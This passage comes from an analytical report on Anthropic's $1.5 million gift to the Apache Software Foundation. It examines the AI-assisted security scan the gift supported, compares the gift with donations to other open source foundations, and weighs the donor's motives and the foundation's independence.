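The ASF did not publish four figures that would show how much the scan achieved:

- **The number of findings.** An average of five per repository would mean 1,150 findings, slightly more than all the security issues the ASF was tracking at the start of June. An average of one would be much easier to handle.
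- **The false positive rate.** Without it, nobody outside the ASF can estimate how much of the volunteers' time the scan wasted.
- **The share of flaws fixed.** In September the ASF said only that repairs were under way.
- **The total cost.** This would include the computing that Anthropic donated, the time of paid staff and the work of volunteers.

It makes sense to keep a list of unfixed flaws by project private, because it would help attackers. But a total for all 230 repositories would give them very little information, and publishing the scan's cost would not expose any flaw.

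Leaders and members of the two teams that ran the scan wrote the report, and the ASF had received money and model access from Anthropic. They had reasons to present the results favourably, including the hope of further access. They are unlikely to have misrepresented the basic facts, because volunteers from 75 PMCs could have contradicted them. The greater risk is that they chose to report what went well.

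Later information hasn't resolved this. In October, Khudairi repeated the number of repositories and referred readers to the September report for the results. The participating projects don't seem to have published accounts of what they received. Private disclosure partly explains why, but a PMC could say whether the findings were useful without describing them.

### Did the $1.5 million pay for it?

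The ASF wrote in its report that "a recent donation by Anthropic" had made the work possible, and later thanked Anthropic for "donated capacity that made this work possible". The first phrase could refer to the $1.5 million, which paid for the start of the initiative, but the similar wording makes it more likely that both phrases refer to the use of Anthropic's models. Khudairi's October article supports this, because it discusses the scan under in-kind donations. The cash donation was also more than four months old by September, so "recent" fits it less well.

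The cash may still have helped with other parts of the work, as the table shows.

| Part of the work | Who provided it | Likely role of the $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Mythos 5 | Anthropic | None |
| Instructions for drafting threat models | Alpha-Omega | None |
| Drafting and reviewing threat models | The ASF's security team and PMC volunteers | Possibly some staff time |
| The audit pipeline | The ASF's Tooling team | Possibly some staff time and model charges |
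| Checking and fixing the findings | PMC volunteers | Probably none |

The donation's possible contributions to the scan are hard to confirm. The ASF thanked Piotr Karwasz, among others, for work on threat models, but it had hired him before the donation. The Tooling team also began its pipeline before the donation, and later moved only small charges for AI models to the initiative's budget.

The scan could probably have happened without the donation. Anthropic announced the money and the access to its models as separate parts of Project Glasswing, and there is no public evidence that the ASF needed one to get the other. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) has since promised free, regular scans by the company's strongest models to individual projects that join. A Kafka maintainer might now be able to get a scan without any money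 from the ASF, although the ASF's security team would not necessarily review the threat model or put the findings in order.

It is harder to say whether the cash could have replaced the access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that companies on its Enterprise plans could scan their own code with the model, so by then this kind of work could be paid for. Scanning 230 repositories would have cost $115,000 at $500 each, or the entire $1.5 million at about $6,500 each. The ASF did not publish how much computing it used, so the donated access could have been worth much less or much more than the cash.

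The cash could matter more as the ASF repeats the scan. The foundation plans to scan only code that has changed since the last scan, to use AI to review incoming vulnerability reports, and to let projects choose their own scans within a token budget that it manages. Anthropic may continue to donate the tokens, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that scan and patch open source software. If the donations stop, the ASF could use what remains of the $1.5 million to buy tokens from Anthropic or another company, or to run more of the pipeline on models it hosts itself.

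## Comparison with other gifts, and the dispute over motive and independence

Between January and April 2026, Anthropic announced donations to at least four open source organisations, including the ASF. The other donations help show what was unusual about the one to the ASF, and are relevant to why Anthropic gave the money and whether it could affect the ASF's independence.

### Similar gifts

In January, the Python Software Foundation (PSF), the non-profit behind the Python programming language, announced that Anthropic was giving it $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*, the PSF plans to build tools that automatically check every package uploaded to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The PSF now relies on people to report bad packages, which others may have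 installed before anyone reports them.

The PSF can also spend the gift on its core work, which includes paying developers to work on Python itself. The ASF couldn't use Anthropic's money that way, because it doesn't pay people to write its projects' code. The PSF also named specific tools to build, so in two years it should be easy to see whether it has built them. The ASF described the purpose of its gift much more broadly.

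In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers deal with the surge in security reports. The seven named donors were Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but they represent five companies, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. In April, Anthropic announced $2.5 million for the same two organisations alongside its $1.5 million gift to the ASF.

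| Recipient (2026) | Cash | Period | Stated purpose | Published restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSF, January | $1.5 million | Two years | Python security and the PSF's core work | Security is the focus but not the only use |
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, March | $12.5 million from five companies | Not stated | Helping maintainers with security reports | Open source security only |
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, April | $2.5 million | Not stated | Helping maintainers respond as AI finds more flaws | None |
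| ASF, April | $1.5 million | Not stated, though the initiative runs for at least three years | Infrastructure, security and community, then Responsible AI | None |

The March and April gifts to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF may overlap. AWS said its share of the $12.5 million was $2.5 million, exactly a fifth. If the five companies gave equal amounts, Anthropic's share was also $2.5 million, the sum it announced three weeks later for the same two organisations. The two gifts are probably the same money, though neither Anthropic nor the Linux Foundation has confirmed this. If so, the ASF's $1.5 million was the only new cash in Project Glasswing, and Anthropic's gifts to the four organisations came to $5.5 million instead of $8 million.

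Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed $4 million in donations and up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Not all of the credits went to open source projects, because Apple, JPMorgan Chase and other large companies are also partners and can use the model on their own private software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Anthropic presumably sets its prices above the cost of running its models, so the credits probably cost it less than their face value.

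The $35 million fund that Anthropic set up in August also consists entirely of credits. The ASF can't pay contractors with credits, so its $1.5 million is worth more to it than the same amount in credits, unless it would have spent the money on Claude anyway.

### Did Anthropic also pay for Alpha-Omega's gift?

Alpha-Omega's $250,000 for the Responsible AI Initiative could include some of Anthropic's money, but probably not much. In March, three weeks before the initiative's launch, AWS described Anthropic as a new member of Alpha-Omega, which had been making grants for four years. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Initiatives* page, Alpha-Omega had also given seed money to the ASF's Tooling Initiative in 2025, so it had a reason to support the ASF that was unrelated to Anthropic.

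The amount was also ordinary for Alpha-Omega. The Linux Foundation counted more than 70 grants totaling over $20 million, an average of somewhat under $300,000.

If the whole $250,000 came from the March money, and the five companies had contributed equally, Anthropic's part would be $50,000, which would raise its share of the initiative's cash from 86 to 89 percent. The other $200,000 would have come from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. So if Alpha-Omega gave the initiative some of Anthropic's money, it probably gave more from Anthropic's competitors.

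These gifts are too few to show what a normal donation from an AI company looks like. Two of them may be the same money, and all date from a four-month period when the number of AI-assisted security reports was rising quickly. It's too early to know whether Anthropic renews its gifts, since the PSF's two years don't end until 2028. Anthropic gave the PSF and the ASF the same amount, which might be its standard figure for large foundations or a coincidence.

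### Repayment or goodwill?

FOSS Force asked whether Anthropic was paying back the open source world or buying goodwill, but did not answer the question. It noted that Anthropic was already popular because of a dispute with the US defence department. The company had refused to relax its limits on using Claude for autonomous targeting and broad public surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. FOSS Force expected the donation to win Anthropic more support within the technology industry.

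Anthropic said it made the donation because AI depends on open source software. In the Linux Foundation's March announcement, Anthropic's security chief, Vitaly Gudanets, had linked this dependence to the company's mission, arguing that a safe transition to much more powerful AI requires investment in the software it runs on.

This explanation is believable but incomplete. Anthropic can use Kafka for free, and a more secure Kafka helps OpenAI as much as it helps Anthropic. A company that cared only about its own costs might therefore wait for its competitors to pay. Competitors can avoid this problem by paying together, as they did in March. But Anthropic gave the ASF $1.5 million on its own, and publicity was the only benefit it didn't have to share with OpenAI.

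The gift could have been made anonymously. The ASF received an anonymous Bronze-level donation that same spring, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Fundraising* (2026). But a secret $1.5 million gift from an AI company would have caused much more suspicion if discovered, and a public gift may encourage others to give.

The gift was very small relative to Anthropic's size. When the PSF announced its own $1.5 million gift, a commenter on its forum made the same point by comparing the sum with several much larger figures, up to $700 billion. Relative to Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, the gift to the ASF is like $1.55 from somebody with $1 million. This comparison exaggerates how easily Anthropic could have given more, because a valuation isn't cash. Still, a gift this small doesn't need an elaborate motive. A modest amount of goodwill, or a slight reduction in the risk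 of another flaw like Log4j's, could have justified it.

AI companies have another commercial reason to help maintainers cope with AI-generated work. AWS wrote that some projects had stopped accepting outside contributions altogether to avoid a flood of AI-generated code. If many more did the same, tools such as Claude Code would be less useful to programmers who want to contribute to open source projects.

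All these motives probably played some part, and the ASF can do the same things with the money whichever was strongest. The motive matters more for whether Anthropic will give again. In May 2025, the ASF's fundraising team reported that some Bronze sponsors had not renewed after search engines changed their algorithms. These companies had sponsored the ASF to improve their search rankings, and this no longer worked. If Anthropic gave mainly for goodwill, it might also stop once it had enough or found a cheaper way to get it. Its dependence on open source software will probably last longer, but that is a reason to want the ASF funded, not necessarily to fund it itself.

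### What about smaller projects?

It's FOSS welcomed the donation but complained that large gifts tend to go to well-established foundations, while many smaller, equally critical projects struggle for money.

One person may maintain a small program that thousands of applications use to read dates. That person probably has no accountant, lawyer or press officer, so a company can't easily give them $1.5 million. Giving the money to the ASF is much simpler, because the ASF can send an invoice and issue a press release. The maintainers who most need help may therefore be the hardest to help. The ASF would have got through the year without Anthropic's donation, which could instead have given 300 individual maintainers $5,000 each.

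Somebody would have to choose those 300 people, check their work and arrange the payments, which is partly what Alpha-Omega is for. Its mission covers small but essential components maintained by individuals, as well as the largest projects. Yet the achievements AWS listed for 2025 all involved well-known names: Rust, Node.js, Python, FreeBSD and Eclipse. Alpha-Omega may have helped smaller projects too, but those examples do little to answer the complaint.

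The ASF also has small projects, such as Thrift, whose volunteers lacked the time to assess security reports. Thrift would benefit if the ASF spent Anthropic's money on its central security team, but a similar project outside any foundation would not.

Free access to AI is easier to distribute widely than cash. Zemlin argued that only organisations with large budgets had been able to afford the best security tools, and that Project Glasswing would make them free for maintainers. But a maintainer who has no time to fix known flaws gains little from learning about more of them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, warned in the March announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He wanted overworked maintainers to get practical help sorting security reports.

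It's FOSS is right about where the money tends to go. But this is a better argument for more gifts to small projects than against the gift to the ASF, since there's no sign that Anthropic would otherwise have given the $1.5 million to individual maintainers.

### Does Anthropic have any formal control?

Anthropic has no seat on the ASF's board and no vote. The Apache Software Foundation (2026) also made the head of the Responsible AI Initiative answerable to the board, which can end the appointment.

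A donor can have some say over how the Apache Software Foundation (ASF) spends its gift. Under the ASF's *Targeted Sponsorship Policy*, a sponsor and the ASF agree on a purpose before the sponsor pays. In the ASF's example, a baseball team asks for bats. A sponsor can pay for bats instead of uniforms but can't choose who bats first. If the sponsor gives $100, $85 buys bats and $15 goes to general costs such as storage and accounting.

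The sponsor has much less power once it has paid. It can't get the money back, even if the ASF doesn't use it, and the ASF alone decides whether to move any leftover funds to general operations. At least 15 percent of the money must go to general services that support the agreed purpose, which would be at least $225,000 of Anthropic's gift. These rules may not apply to the gift. If they don't, and Anthropic attached no other conditions, the ASF has even more freedom.

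A gift to the foundation would also be a poor way to buy changes to a particular program. A fuller copy of the Apache Software Foundation's policy lists "developing code" among the uses of targeted money that the foundation is highly unlikely to approve. If Anthropic wanted Kafka to work better with Claude, it would do better to have one of its own programmers write the feature and offer it to Kafka's PMC, which could still refuse it.

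The Apache Software Foundation (ASF) also reserves the right to decline any sponsor, and it has invited other AI companies to support the initiative. If OpenAI gave the same amount, it would have as much standing as Anthropic. On paper, the ASF is therefore well protected from its donors, and better protected than the Linux Foundation, where large members appoint directors.

The invitation to competitors has had little practical effect so far. In October, PlusOne still named only Anthropic and Alpha-Omega as the initiative's backers.

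### Influence without a vote

The more serious concern is that Anthropic could influence the ASF without asking for anything. The gift equals more than half of the foundation's budgeted income for 2027, and an organisation that receives that much from an AI company may start to pay more attention to AI.

Some evidence supports this. The further initiatives the ASF mentioned in 2025 concerned security requirements, but the next one it launched was about AI and had an annual target more than six times the cost of the Tooling Initiative.

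But the ASF was already becoming more involved with AI. It had published rules on AI-written code before the initiative existed, its Tooling team was scanning code with AI before the donation, and it would have had to respond to the surge in security reports anyway. The gift probably affected the scale and speed of the ASF's work on AI more than its direction.

#### Dependence on Anthropic's models

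In August the ASF scanned 230 repositories using Anthropic's model and software. There's no sign that the ASF promised to use only Anthropic's tools, and its gateway, its own audit pipeline and Magpie can all work with other models.

If Anthropic withdrew its free access, the ASF would keep all of these, along with its projects' threat models, but it would lose the model that did the hardest analysis.

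How serious that loss would be depends on how much better Mythos is than the alternatives. The ASF has compared the Glasswing scan with its own pipeline, which might show this, but it has not published the results. Publishing them, including anything Mythos did badly, would be a good sign of independence, because an organisation that hopes for more free access has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that provides it. There is no evidence that the ASF has kept the comparison private for this reason.

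#### The next gift

The ASF's ordinary fundraising has become harder. Its fundraising team reported that during 2025 many sponsors had smaller budgets, laid off staff and took longer to make decisions. At least two moved from Gold to Silver sponsorship, which halved what they paid. Sponsorship income still grew slightly in the 2026 financial year, but the strain would make another large gift from Anthropic very welcome.

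The treasurer recorded the $1.5 million as a "one-time contribution", according to the Apache Software Foundation's May minutes, which suggests that the ASF isn't counting on another. By contrast, another company promised in August 2025 to give the value of a Platinum sponsorship every year for three years. The total is only about $375,000, but the ASF can plan around it.

A one-time gift can still create dependence if it pays for continuing costs. If the ASF spent $500,000 of the gift each year on contractors and AI subscriptions, the money would run out after three years. The contractors would still need paying, and the projects would be used to having the AI. The ASF would then have to find another donor, cut the work or ask Anthropic for more money. Anthropic still wouldn't have a vote, but the ASF's staff would have a strong reason not to displease it.

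The planned deficit for 2027 makes this a realistic risk, since Anthropic's gift would cover almost two years of deficits that size. The risk would be much smaller if the ASF spent the money on one-time work, such as a security review of its oldest projects, or spread it over a longer period.

The initiative depends more on Anthropic than the foundation does. Anthropic supplied most of the initiative's cash, so the initiative might have to shrink without another gift from Anthropic or another donor. The foundation could cope with losing a Platinum sponsorship, which is less than 7 percent of its annual sponsorship income.

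### Debate within the ASF

ASF members have not publicly argued about whether to accept Anthropic's money. The concerns in the board's minutes are practical, such as how to track the spending. In May the chair reported "numerous internal discussions" but didn't name the subjects. Members can also talk privately, including on the initiative's own discussion list, so the lack of a public argument is only weak evidence that they agree.

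The clearest criticism from inside the ASF came from the founders of Magpie, who objected to maintainers having to rely on free access from AI companies. Their complaint was about access to AI in general, not the $1.5 million. Three of the ASF's nine directors, Zili Chen, Justin Mclean and Jean-Baptiste Onofré, were among the founding members proposed in May. They may not have agreed with every part of the proposal, but the board had probably heard the argument.

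The ASF could even use Anthropic's money to help pay for the founders' preferred solution, a model run by the ASF itself. No published description of the gift rules out spending it on computers and other developers' open-weight models.
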